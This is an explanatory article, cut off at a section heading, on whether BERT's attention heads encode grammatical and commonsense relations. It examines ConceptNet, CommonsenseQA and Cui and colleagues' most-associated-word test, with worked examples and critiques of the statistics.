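# Attention heads as measures of commonsense links in BERT, and what they show about encoded knowledge

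## BERT, ConceptNet and CommonsenseQA

BERT is a neural network that Google released in 2018 for reading text. It turns each word of a passage into a list of numbers, then updates those numbers through a series of layers, using information from the other words. Attention heads control how much each word draws on the others by computing a weight for every pair of words. Since anyone can inspect these weights, researchers soon began to read them as a record of which words the model connects. One line of this work concerns common sense. If a question mentions a bird and the right answer is "countryside", then a head in which "countryside" draws heavily on "bird" might measure how strongly BERT links the two. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest attempt to use heads this way. To judge it, a reader needs to know how BERT works,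 where the expected links come from (a graph of everyday facts called ConceptNet), and how other researchers built a quiz, CommonsenseQA, from that graph.

### From text to vectors

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the network. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total, and 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each and 340 million parameters.

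Text enters BERT as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. In BERT-base, each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of a vector for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second segment of the input. Every input begins with a special token, [CLS], which corresponds to no word. Its vector passes through all the layers like the others and picks up information from the other tokens' vectors. Its final state feeds the output layer when the task calls for a single output for the whole input.

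Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from a collection of books and English Wikipedia. In the main training task, they picked 15% of the tokens at random and had the network predict them from the text on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask token, and either swapped the rest for random tokens or left them unchanged. BERT was not given a list of commonsense facts, but a network has to learn a good deal about which words go together to predict missing ones well, which is why researchers might look for common sense in it.

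BERT's second training task was to predict whether one segment followed the other in the source. Only this task trained the final [CLS] vector directly, and Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence without further training.

### What one attention head computes

The mechanism comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the family of networks to which BERT belongs. A head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors, the token's query, key and value. In BERT-base each has 64 entries. The match between one token's query and another token's key decides how much of the other token's value flows to the first. With all queries stacked in a matrix $Q$, keys in $K$ and values in $V$:

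$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax works on each row separately. It replaces each number $x$ with $e^x$ and divides by the row's new total, so the entries in each row are positive and sum to 1. The entry $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$.

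Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_k$. With 64 entries, typical scores would be around 8 in magnitude, and the softmax would often give nearly all the weight to one token, which makes the gradients very small. Dividing by 8 reduces the typical magnitude to about 1.

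The following example uses invented numbers. Its input has three tokens, "bird", "in" and "countryside", and its queries and keys are shortened to four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$. The query of "countryside" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | $e^x$ | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
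| in | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 1) |
| countryside | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (1, 1) |

The head's output for "countryside" is the average of the value vectors under these weights:

$$0.665 \cdot (1, 0) + 0.090 \cdot (0, 1) + 0.245 \cdot (1, 1) = (0.910,\ 0.335)$$

The new vector for "countryside" therefore comes mostly from the value vector of "bird". If the query of "bird" is (0, 0, 2, 0), the same keys yield weights of 0.576 for "bird" and 0.212 for each of the others. The weight from "countryside" to "bird" is thus 0.665, but the weight from "bird" to "countryside" is 0.212, so a link between two concepts measured this way has a direction. Each weight also depends on the other tokens in the sentence, because the weights must sum to 1. Adding a fourth token with the same key as "bird" lowers the 0.665 to 0.40, even though the query of "countryside" and the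 key of "bird" stay the same.

The twelve heads of a layer run in parallel. The layer joins their outputs into one vector of 768 entries per token, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the token's previous vector. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, widening its vector to 3,072 entries, narrowing it again and adding the result to the token's vector. Only the heads move information between tokens, but the feed-forward network holds about two thirds of the layer's parameters.

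### ConceptNet

ConceptNet is a graph whose nodes are words and short phrases and whose edges are labeled with relations. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, write each edge as a triple of start, relation and end, for example (dog, HasA, tail). The graph uses 36 core relations. Most have a direction, but a few, such as Synonym and Antonym, hold in both directions. Each edge also has a weight.

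That release had over 21 million edges, and 18.1 million of them came from the online dictionary Wiktionary. Much of the everyday knowledge came from Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected simple statements from the public, and from online games designed to elicit more of them. Most nodes are plain words with all their meanings, so "lead" the metal shares a node with "lead" the verb. A triple in ConceptNet records a connection that some person or dictionary stated, so a missing triple is poor evidence that two things are unconnected.

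### How CommonsenseQA was made

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *COMMONSENSEQA*, built a multiple-choice test from ConceptNet. They kept 22 relations, dropping very general ones such as RelatedTo, and discarded concepts that were not in English or were longer than four words. This left 236,208 triples. They call the first concept in each triple the question concept and the second the answer concept.

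Next they looked for question concepts linked to three answer concepts by the same relation. Their example is "river", which AtLocation links to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". A paid worker saw these words and wrote three questions about rivers, each with a different one of the three answers as the only correct one. For "waterfall", the worker asked where on a river someone could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. For "bridge", the worker asked where someone could stand to watch the water fall while staying dry.

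Workers then added two more wrong answers to each question. They chose one from the ConceptNet concepts with the same relation to the question concept (for the waterfall question, "pebble") and made up the other ("mountain"). Cui and colleagues describe both as unrelated to the question concept in ConceptNet, but by the test creators' account the first is related to it.

The difference matters for measuring commonsense links. On the builders' account, at least four of the five candidates have the same ConceptNet relation to "river", so a reader cannot use the triple to choose among them. The upright cup and the lack of rain single out the waterfall. A head that registered only the ConceptNet link should give similar readings for the waterfall, the bridge, the valley and the pebble.

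The workers also did not see the name of the relation, and their questions often test a different one. "What do audiences clap for?" was written from an AtLocation triple but tests knowledge of social custom. AtLocation triples are the source of 47.3% of the questions, and Causes triples are the source of another 17.3%. Talmor and colleagues examined 100 questions by hand to identify what a person would need to know to answer them. They counted an average of 1.75 kinds of knowledge per question, and 41% of the questions required spatial knowledge. A result for "AtLocation questions" therefore applies to questions written from AtLocation triples, and many of those questions are not about location.

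A separate group of workers checked the questions, and 12,247 passed. Ten people wrote more than 85% of the questions, so the dataset may contain their habits of phrasing, which a model could exploit.

### How BERT answers, and how well

BERT does not see the five candidates together. For each one it reads a separate sequence: [CLS], the question, a separator, the candidate, and another separator. The output layer is a single learned vector $w$. Its dot product with the final [CLS] vector $c_i$ is the score of candidate $i$, and a softmax turns the five scores into probabilities:

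$$p_i = \frac{e^{w \cdot c_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{w \cdot c_j}}$$

The candidate with the highest score is the model's answer. The model processes each candidate separately, so no head computes attention between "waterfall" and "bridge".

The formula also limits how a link between an answer word and a question word can affect the score. If "waterfall" draws on "river" in the fifth layer, the vector of "waterfall" changes, and that change can reach the score if [CLS] draws on "waterfall" in a later layer, either directly or through other tokens. In the final layer, whatever "waterfall" draws from "river" stays in the final vector of "waterfall", which the output layer does not use. The final-layer attention weight from the answer to the question concept may therefore correlate with the model's choice, but it cannot affect that choice.

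There are two ways to train BERT on the test. Training the fine-tuned model adjusts all of BERT's parameters together with $w$, so its heads may behave differently than they did after the original training. Training the frozen model changes only the new output layer, so any relation a researcher reads from its heads must come from BERT's original training.

On the 1,147 questions that Cui and colleagues used, the fine-tuned BERT-base scored 58.59% and the frozen one 39.23%, where guessing gives 20%. The frozen score is not a reliable measure of the common sense in the original BERT. Training the output layer on labelled questions may have raised it, while the frozen [CLS] vector is a poor source of such knowledge, given what it was trained for. A frozen model's score also depends a good deal on how its vectors are used. On another task, finding names in text, Devlin and colleagues fed every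 token's vectors from the top four layers of a frozen BERT-base into a small recurrent network. This scored 96.1 on the standard accuracy measure, against 96.4 with fine-tuning.

In the 2019 CommonsenseQA paper, the best system was a fine-tuned BERT-large, with 55.9% accuracy. Humans scored 88.9%, based on the majority answer of five workers on each of 100 questions. Talmor and colleagues also tested an easier version, with random ConceptNet concepts as the wrong answers, on which BERT-large scored 92.3%. So a fine-tuned BERT could usually tell a concept related to the question from an unrelated one, but had trouble choosing among several related concepts.

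The gap to humans has since closed. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, tested models on 200 of the questions. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights, scored 90.5% when it reasoned before answering, and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna both scored 86.5% without reasoning. With so few questions, the standard error is about two points for these scores, and it is about three for the human figure, so the models are roughly at the human level and the test can hardly rank them. Much smaller and older models come fairly close: *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports 83.4% for Qwen-2.5 7B and 76.9% for Llama-3 8B on 1,000 questions. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, included CommonsenseQA among 60 benchmarks they examined for saturation, which occurs when the top models have similar scores near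 a ceiling. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often. The questions have also been public for years, so some may have been in the training data of newer models.

### Present, used and stored

Talmor and colleagues inferred from BERT-large's margin over chance that language models can "store large amounts of information related to commonsense knowledge". But the score measures only the model's answers, and inferring from it that the model stores such knowledge requires several further claims.

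A relation is *present* in a model if someone can read it from the model's internal numbers. A head in which "countryside" reliably gives more weight to "bird" than to any other word in the question would be evidence that a relation between the two words is present. The network may still not use that relation.

A relation is *used* if it affects the model's answers. Showing this requires changing the attention weight or removing the head, then checking whether the answer changes. A correlation between strong links and chosen answers is not enough, because two words that often appear together in Wikipedia might get both a high attention weight and a high score, with neither the weight nor the score causing the other.

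A relation is *stored* in a head if the parameters that encode it are in that head and not elsewhere in the network. Attention weights are weak evidence of this, because a head computes them from the vectors it receives. By the eighth layer, seven layers of heads and feed-forward networks have already processed "bird" and "countryside". If one of those feed-forward networks had added the association to the vector for "bird", a later head that only passed it along could still show a high weight, and removing that head could still reduce the model's accuracy.

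## How single heads came to be read as detectors of word relations

Researchers looked for grammar in BERT's attention heads before they looked for common sense, and Cui and colleagues took their basic test from that earlier work. A researcher takes one head and one word, finds the other word that gets the highest attention weight, and checks whether an annotator linked the same two words. Grammar suits this test because linguists have annotated large collections of text with the correct links. When researchers applied the test to meaning, and then to common sense, they had smaller test sets and were less certain which links were correct.

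### A head as a classifier

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a classifier that needs no training. They began with dependency grammar, in which every word in a sentence except one depends on another word, its parent. In "the dog chased the ball", "ball" depends on "chased" as its direct object, and each "the" depends on the noun after it as its determiner. If a head's highest attention weight from "ball" goes to "chased", its prediction for that direct object counts as correct.

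Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, write the score as a formula. Let $E$ be the set of annotated pairs $(i, j)$ for one relation in one direction, for example from objects to verbs. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\left|\{(i,j) \in E : j = \arg\max_k \alpha_{ik}\}\right|}{|E|}$$

where $\alpha_{ik}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to word $k$. Only the ranking matters. A weight of 0.1 counts as much as a weight of 0.9, as long as no other word receives more.

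Clark and colleagues first converted attention between tokens into attention between words, because about 8% of the words in their data consisted of several tokens. They added up the weights going to a word's tokens and averaged the weights coming from them, so the weights from each word still sum to 1. They also ignored [CLS] and the separator token [SEP], although [SEP] alone receives more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. If a head gave 0.90 to [SEP] and 0.06 to the verb, the verb would still count as its prediction. They report that ignoring these tokens made little difference to accuracy for most heads.

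Word position is a more serious complication. A determiner usually comes just before its noun, so a head that always gave the most weight to the next word would do fairly well on determiners without representing any grammar. For each relation, Clark and colleagues used the most accurate fixed distance between words as a baseline. They tested the heads on text from the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed-offset baseline (%) |
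|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle ("give up") | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun ("stock market") | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |

The direct-object head is the best evidence, because no rule that picks a word at a fixed distance comes near its accuracy. The 99.1% accuracy for particles is less informative than the 76.3% for objects of prepositions, and the head for noun modifiers does no better than a position rule. The possessive figure also depends on how Clark and colleagues scored it. They counted the head's attention as correct even though it linked the "'s" to the owner's noun phrase differently from the annotation.

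Each row reports the best of 144 heads, tried in both directions. Choosing the best of so many raises the top score only slightly when a common relation has thousands of examples, but with a few dozen examples, a head could score well by luck. No single head did well on grammar as a whole. The best, head 7-6, found the right parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word to the right.

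They then turned to coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing, such as a name and a later "she". Coreference depends more on meaning, and the linked words are usually further apart. In head 5-4, the highest attention weight from a later mention went to a correct earlier one 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest other mention was correct 27% of the time, choosing the nearest with the same main word 52%, and a simple system of hand-written rules 69%.

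Clark and colleagues said they wanted to find out what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions. They considered a head that tracks a relation an important finding even if a later task does not use it. In the terms set out earlier, they were testing whether a relation is present.

### The less favourable reading

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on BERT-large and on RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained for longer. They ignored the direction of each link. The best of BERT-large's 384 heads found 86.4% of direct objects, against 40.5% for the best fixed offset, and 60.7% of subjects, against 40.4%. For adjectives modifying nouns, the figures were closer, at 84.0% and 78.7%.

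They also ran the test on a BERT-large with random weights, whose best heads scored between 11% and 22%. Because they picked the best heads there too, these scores show roughly how much a search over hundreds of heads can produce by itself. The object and subject heads score well above that range.

Htut and colleagues were disappointed by the results for whole sentences. They used an algorithm that finds the complete tree of links with the highest total weight, and gave it the correct root word. The trees from single heads were only slightly better than a chain linking each word to its neighbour. They concluded that some BERT heads specialise in particular relations but none covers syntax in general, and that attention weights "may not reveal much of the syntactic knowledge" that other methods find in these models. So even if every head scores poorly on a relation, that is only weak evidence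 that BERT doesn't encode it.

Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) were more positive in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*. They recovered full trees from single heads of multilingual BERT in 18 languages, with above-baseline accuracy. The disagreement is partly about how large a margin matters. When Limisiewicz and colleagues built English trees from the best single head of BERT-base, 37.2% of the links were right, against 35.5% from linking neighbouring words. Averaging up to four heads per relation and then combining the relations raised the share to 52.0%. A single head often covered only part of a relation. For adjectives, one head handled nearby nouns and another handled distant ones.

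Even when a head reliably favours grammatically related words, position remains a possible explanation. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The Heads Hypothesis*, tested heads in four fine-tuned versions of BERT-base and required each head's preference for a kind of token to be statistically reliable across sentences. On average, 71% of the heads that favoured grammatically related words also favoured nearby words. Some heads with high average scores failed the test because a few sentences with extreme values had raised their averages.

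Htut and colleagues also compared heads before and after fine-tuning, which matters for later claims that training on CommonsenseQA strengthens commonsense links. Training on judgments of grammaticality changed little. Training on whether one sentence follows logically from another raised accuracy on some long-distance relations. For clauses that serve as subjects, it rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. But every score they give for this relation is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that they had only 27 examples and that the rise would amount to four more clauses identified correctly.

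### Whether syntax heads affect the model

In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) later intervened on four heads of this kind in the small version of GPT-2. An earlier study had picked out these heads because their highest weight from a verb went to its subject more often than position would predict. Given "The woman by the window is", a model should prefer "amused" as the next word if it treats "woman" as the subject, and "dusty" if it treats "window" as the subject. Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to put their entire weight from the verb on the wrong noun.

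They measured the result on a scale where 1 matches the model's behaviour when the true subject is the only noun and 0 matches its behaviour when the wrong noun is the only one. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. They then compared these heads with random sets of four. The syntax heads' effect was not reliably larger on the chosen word pairs, though it narrowly was on the full distribution over next words. The test used only one small model and fewer than 50 sentences, so the syntax heads may still play a modest role, but information about the subject evidently also reaches the prediction by other routes.

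The heads may matter more while a model is learning. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT-base from scratch and found that heads specialised in grammar appeared abruptly, shortly before the model began to assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. When they penalised attention between grammatically linked words throughout training, that ability did not develop. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting missing words, so it may have damaged more than grammar. Across ordinary training runs that differed only in their random starting point, models that scored higher on Clark and colleagues' test were not better at grammar, which is a reason not to use the best head's score to compare how much knowledge two models encode.

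### Relations of meaning

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) shifted the focus from grammar to meaning. They used FrameNet, a database of example sentences in which annotators marked the participants in a situation. The verb "sell", for instance, evokes a commercial transaction with a buyer, a seller and goods. In "He was becoming agitated", the annotation links "agitated" to "he", the person who feels the emotion.

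The researchers kept 473 sentences of at most 12 tokens in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart. The minimum distance prevented heads that mostly attend to neighbouring tokens from scoring high regardless of the link. For each head, they took the highest attention weight on any token pair in the annotated link in each sentence, then averaged these weights over all sentences. Two of BERT-base's 144 heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209.

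These numbers are average weights, so they are not comparable with the accuracies above. A head that spread its attention evenly over 12 tokens and two special ones would give each a weight of 0.07, and taking the highest of several pairs raises the average even if the head's attention is unrelated to frames. Kovaleva and colleagues note that both values are above the 99th percentile for all heads. If they mean the percentile of the 144 averages, the top one or two heads would exceed it in any data. A comparison with equally distant but unrelated words in the same sentences would have been more informative.

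They called the result "limited evidence" and then tested whether the two heads mattered. Replacing either head's attention weights with equal ones did not lower accuracy on any of the language-understanding tasks they tried. Those tasks may not need frame relations, and other heads may carry the same information, but the test does not support the idea that BERT uses these heads for such relations.

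### The maximum attention score

Klein and Nabi (2019), in *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning*, used attention weights directly to find what a pronoun refers to when grammar leaves it open. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small", "it" refers to the suitcase, but changing "small" to "big" makes it refer to the trophy. A method that only measured how well each noun goes with "it" would choose the same noun both times and get one of the two wrong.

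Klein and Nabi took BERT-base without any further training and combined all 144 heads into what they call the maximum attention score. Let $A_c(l,h)$ be the attention weight between the pronoun and candidate $c$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. A mask keeps this weight only where the candidate beats its rivals:

$$M_c(l,h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A_c(l,h) \text{ is the highest of all candidates} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

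The score is the candidate's share of all the weight that survives:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\sum_{l,h} A_c(l,h)\, M_c(l,h)}{\sum_{c'} \sum_{l,h} A_{c'}(l,h)\, M_{c'}(l,h)}$$

Here is the calculation for three heads, with invented weights.

| Head | "trophy" | "suitcase" | Kept for "trophy" | Kept for "suitcase" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
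| 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The suitcase scores 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54 and the trophy 0.30 / 0.65 = 0.46, so the method correctly picks the suitcase. Without the mask, the trophy would win by 0.47 to 0.45. The result depends on the third head, where the suitcase leads by only 0.03, but the mask discards the trophy's 0.12 and keeps the suitcase's full 0.15. Small differences across many heads can therefore combine to determine which candidate the method picks.

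On PDP-60, a set of 60 pronoun questions, the method scored 68.3%. The best earlier system, which used a trained network and three knowledge bases, had scored 66.7%. These are 41 and 40 correct answers, a difference of one question. The best earlier method without labelled training data had 60.0%, or 36 correct. For a score near 68% on 60 questions the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.683 \times 0.317}{60}} \approx 0.06$$

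or six percentage points, so even the five-question lead is less than two standard errors.

WSC-273 is a harder set of 273 questions, most of them in pairs like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. Klein and Nabi report 60.3% on it, against 57.1% for the best rival they compare. (The 60.3% must be slightly off, since 164 correct answers would be 60.1% and 165 would be 60.4%.) The standard error is about three points, so the lead over the rival is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The lead over guessing is more than three standard errors. BERT's attention weights carried some information about the right noun, but not enough to resolve most of the questions that guessing would miss.

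Klein and Nabi thought that BERT had learned complex relationships between entities, but that commonsense reasoning might need more than a language model trained on large amounts of text. Cui and colleagues cite them among researchers sceptical that such models capture structured commonsense knowledge.

### Training a classifier on the heads

Tikhonov and Ryabinin (2021), in *It's All in the Heads*, tested the maximum attention score on a much larger set of questions, assembling 3,961 pronoun problems in six languages, 2,325 of them in English. With multilingual BERT, the method scored 52.3% on the English problems (standard error about one point), barely above guessing. This suggests that Klein and Nabi's earlier result does not carry over easily, though it is not a direct replication because both the model and most of the questions differ.

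Their own method learns from labelled examples how much each head should count. They masked the pronoun and took each head's attention weight from each candidate to it, averaging over tokens for longer candidates. Subtracting the second candidate's weight from the first's gives one number $d_k$ for head $k$. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the first candidate is right:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k w_k d_k)}}$$

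The classifier learns the coefficients $w_k$ and the constant $b$ in training. In the trophy example, the three differences are 0.20, −0.15 and −0.03. If every coefficient is 1 and $b$ is 0, the sum is 0.02 and the answer is the trophy. Doubling the second coefficient makes the sum −0.13, and the answer becomes the suitcase. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on what the classifier learned from the labels.

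This helped little with multilingual BERT, where classifiers trained on one of the other languages scored between 49.8% and 55.5% on the English questions. Results were better with XLM-R-Large, a multilingual model with 384 heads. Tikhonov and Ryabinin also ranked its heads by the size of their coefficients, then repeated both methods with only the five heads that ranked highest across languages, and again with five random heads. All scores below are for the same English questions.

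| Heads of XLM-R-Large | Maximum attention score (%) | Classifier trained on Japanese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 384 | 57.2 | 70.1 |
| Five random heads | 57.8 | 66.0 |
| Five selected heads | 65.8 | 68.9 |

Tikhonov and Ryabinin infer that a small set of heads specialises in commonsense reasoning in every language. A classifier trained only on Japanese answers 70.1% of English questions correctly, as many as a version of the whole model fine-tuned on Japanese. But in the middle row, five random heads with learned coefficients did as well as the five selected heads did under the untrained rule, which counts against the idea of a few specialists. Useful information seems to be spread over many heads, and training makes it easier to extract, for example by giving a negative coefficient to a head that tends to favour the wrong noun. The 65.8% also depends on labels, because labelled examples,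 including English ones, determined which five heads to keep.

Clark and colleagues had found a similar gap between single heads and combinations in grammar. A classifier with two learned coefficients per head, one for each direction of attention, found the right parent for 61% of words, compared with 34.5% for the best single head. Letting the coefficients depend on the words involved raised this to 77%. A small network given only the words and the distance between them reached 58%, so a good part of the combined classifier's accuracy could be reached without BERT. The attention weights did contribute, though, since the same classifier scored only 30% on a BERT whose weights were random apart from its word and position vectors.

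If a single head, used without further training, scores well above what word position and a search over many heads would produce, that is evidence that the relation can be read directly from that head, since the labels only helped to choose it. A trained combination of heads supports the broader but weaker claim that the heads together contain enough information for a classifier to recover the relation after seeing labelled examples. The relation may not be visible in any one head, and BERT itself may not combine the heads as the classifier does. The classifier may also have learned part of the relation from the labels, which control tasks can measure. Limisiewicz and colleagues' method is intermediate, because it combines several heads by averaging them but uses labels only to choose which ones. For most relations, ten annotated sentences were enough to choose heads that beat the positional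 baseline.

Training can also change the attention weights. *Attention-based Contrastive Learning for Winograd Schemas* (2021) reports that after such training, attention was more concentrated on the right candidate than on the wrong one, especially in the last three layers. This finding concerns what a model can acquire through training and does not show how much of the pattern was there before.

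Cui and colleagues used single heads without further training in their most associated word test, so no added classifier could learn the link between a question and its answer. Following earlier work, they reported the result for the best of the 144 heads, along with the average over all of them. The relation they tested was harder to define than that between a verb and its direct object. A parsed sentence has one correct verb for each object, but a question about a bird in the countryside may contain several words that a sensible reader would connect with the answer. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), which matches heads to relations in newer models such as Gemma 3, lists the need for well-defined relations between tokens as a limitation of its method.

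## Testing whether the answer word attends to the right question word

The test for common sense has the same form as the test for grammar, but it uses a candidate answer and the question concept instead of an object and its verb. *Does BERT Solve Commonsense Task via Commonsense Knowledge?* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the study, concluded that BERT's heads capture "structured commonsense knowledge". The title of the version published in August 2021 replaced "knowledge" with "cues", which is more cautious and fits this first test better.

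### The most associated word

Cui and colleagues started with the 1,221 development questions of CommonsenseQA. The test requires the question concept to appear in the question, so they dropped questions that paraphrase the concept instead of using its ConceptNet form, leaving 1,147.

BERT reads the question together with an answer. For each head, the researchers look only at the attention weights that go from the answer to the question. Many answers have more than one token, so they average over the answer's tokens. If $T$ is the set of those tokens and $Q$ the set of question tokens, the link weight to question token $i$ is

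$$\bar{\alpha}_i = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{ji}$$

and the most associated word is the one with the highest link weight:

$$\mu = \arg\max_{i \in Q} \bar{\alpha}_i$$

The head scores a hit if $\mu$ is one of the tokens of the question concept, a set called $C$ here. Over $D$ test cases, the accuracy of head $h$ is its share of hits:

$$\text{acc}(h) = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\left[\mu_d(h) \in C_d\right]$$

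Cui and colleagues report two summaries of the 144 accuracies:

$$\text{acc}^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{144} \sum_{h} \text{acc}(h), \qquad \text{acc}^{\text{max}} = \max_h \text{acc}(h)$$

They include the average to gauge how widespread the pattern is.

For comparison they calculate how often a head would hit if it picked a question token at random:

$$\text{acc}^{\text{chance}} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{|C_d|}{|Q_d|}$$

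This comes to 10.53%. It is higher than 7.5%, or 1/13.4, the chance of picking one particular token from a CommonsenseQA question of average length (13.4 tokens), because some concepts have several tokens and short questions raise the average. For example, with one question of 5 tokens and one of 20, the chance of hitting a single token averages 12.5%, but it is only 8% for a question of their average length, 12.5 tokens.

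The river question from CommonsenseQA shows the procedure. It asks where on a river someone could "hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day". The answer is "waterfall" and the question concept is "river". The weights below are invented, and the split of "waterfall" into two BERT tokens is an assumption.

| Attention goes to | From "water-" | From "-fall" | Link weight (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
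| river | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| water | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| cup | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| catch | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| sunny | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The 12 other question words together | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Special tokens and the answer itself | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The most associated word is "river", so this head scores a hit. The 0.62 that goes elsewhere and the narrow margin over "water" do not affect the score. If another head gave "water" 0.13 and "river" 0.12, it would score a miss, even though a waterfall is clearly related to water. Because the test can count a sensible link as an error, the accuracies understate how often heads link the answer to a sensible word.

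Talmor and colleagues tried to keep such rival links out of the questions by telling the workers to avoid words strongly related to the answer, such as "open" when the answer is "door". They still found surface clues to the answer in 35% of the 100 questions they later examined. But the instruction can also make the test easier. Where a worker followed it, the question concept may be the only word in the question connected to the answer, so even a head that registers only loose associations between words would find it.

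### Results on 1,147 questions

| | Average over 144 heads (%) | Best head (%) | Label of best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform chance | 10.53 | 10.53 | – |
| Pre-trained BERT | 12.38 | 46.82 | 9-0 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 17.35 | 49.22 | 8-7 |

The labels count layers and heads from 0, so 9-0 is the first head of the tenth layer. Cui and colleagues read the second row as evidence that BERT acquired commonsense knowledge in its original training, and the third as evidence that training on CommonsenseQA strengthened it.

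The average for pre-trained BERT is less than two percentage points above chance. The paper reports that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but it is small and varies across layers. The first, tenth and eleventh layers average 22.95%, 18.68% and 22.22%. The other nine layers average 9.4%, and six of the twelve layers are below chance.

Many heads respond to position, which may be one reason for the low layers. Clark and colleagues found nine heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the token just before or just after the current one. Because the answer comes after the question, any attention such a head has left for the question may go mostly to the question's last words, which are "sunny day" in the river question. Clark and colleagues also suspect that a head attends to the separator token as a way of doing nothing when its usual function doesn't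 apply. The test still picks a most associated word for such a head, using whatever small weights remain.

Fine-tuning raised the average score by five points and the best score by 2.4. The 2.4-point gain is weak evidence, because each best score has a standard error of about 1.5 points and the two scores come from different heads. The score of the best head in the tenth layer fell from 46.82% to 46.31%.

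The rise in the average is too broad to put down to sampling error, but it need not mean that the model learned to use these links. In the final layer the average rose from 14.47% to 19.78%, slightly more than in the model as a whole. In that layer, a weight from the answer to the question concept cannot affect the model's choice, so training had no direct reason to increase it. The weight can still change as a side effect, since each head uses the same query and key matrices for every token, and earlier layers now pass it different vectors. If side effects can produce a rise of five points in the final layer, they may also account for much of the rise elsewhere. (What training on a task without commonsense content would do to these averages is a question for control fine-tuning.)

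Cui and colleagues probably ran the test on all five candidate answers to each question, including the four wrong ones. The best first-layer head of pre-trained BERT has a published accuracy of 46.16%, which is impossible with 1,147 cases, one per question, because 529 hits would give 46.12% and 530 would give 46.21%. With 5,735 cases, five per question, 2,647 hits give 46.16%. Including the wrong answers is mostly legitimate by ConceptNet's standard, because at least three of them have the same relation to the question concept as the right one. But it means a head gets as much credit for linking "pebble" to "river" as for linking "waterfall" to "river".

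They repeated the test on two larger collections of sentences, one from Open Mind Common Sense and one from Wikipedia. They kept only sentences with exactly one pair of linked concepts and report results consistent with those for CommonsenseQA. The pattern therefore extends beyond quiz questions and the few people who wrote most of them. Having only one linked pair also removes some of the ambiguity in the river question. But these sentences can connect the two concepts grammatically, as in "you may find a bird in the countryside". In that sentence, "bird" is the only noun apart from "countryside", so a head could attend to it without any information about where birds live.

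### Picking the best of 144 heads

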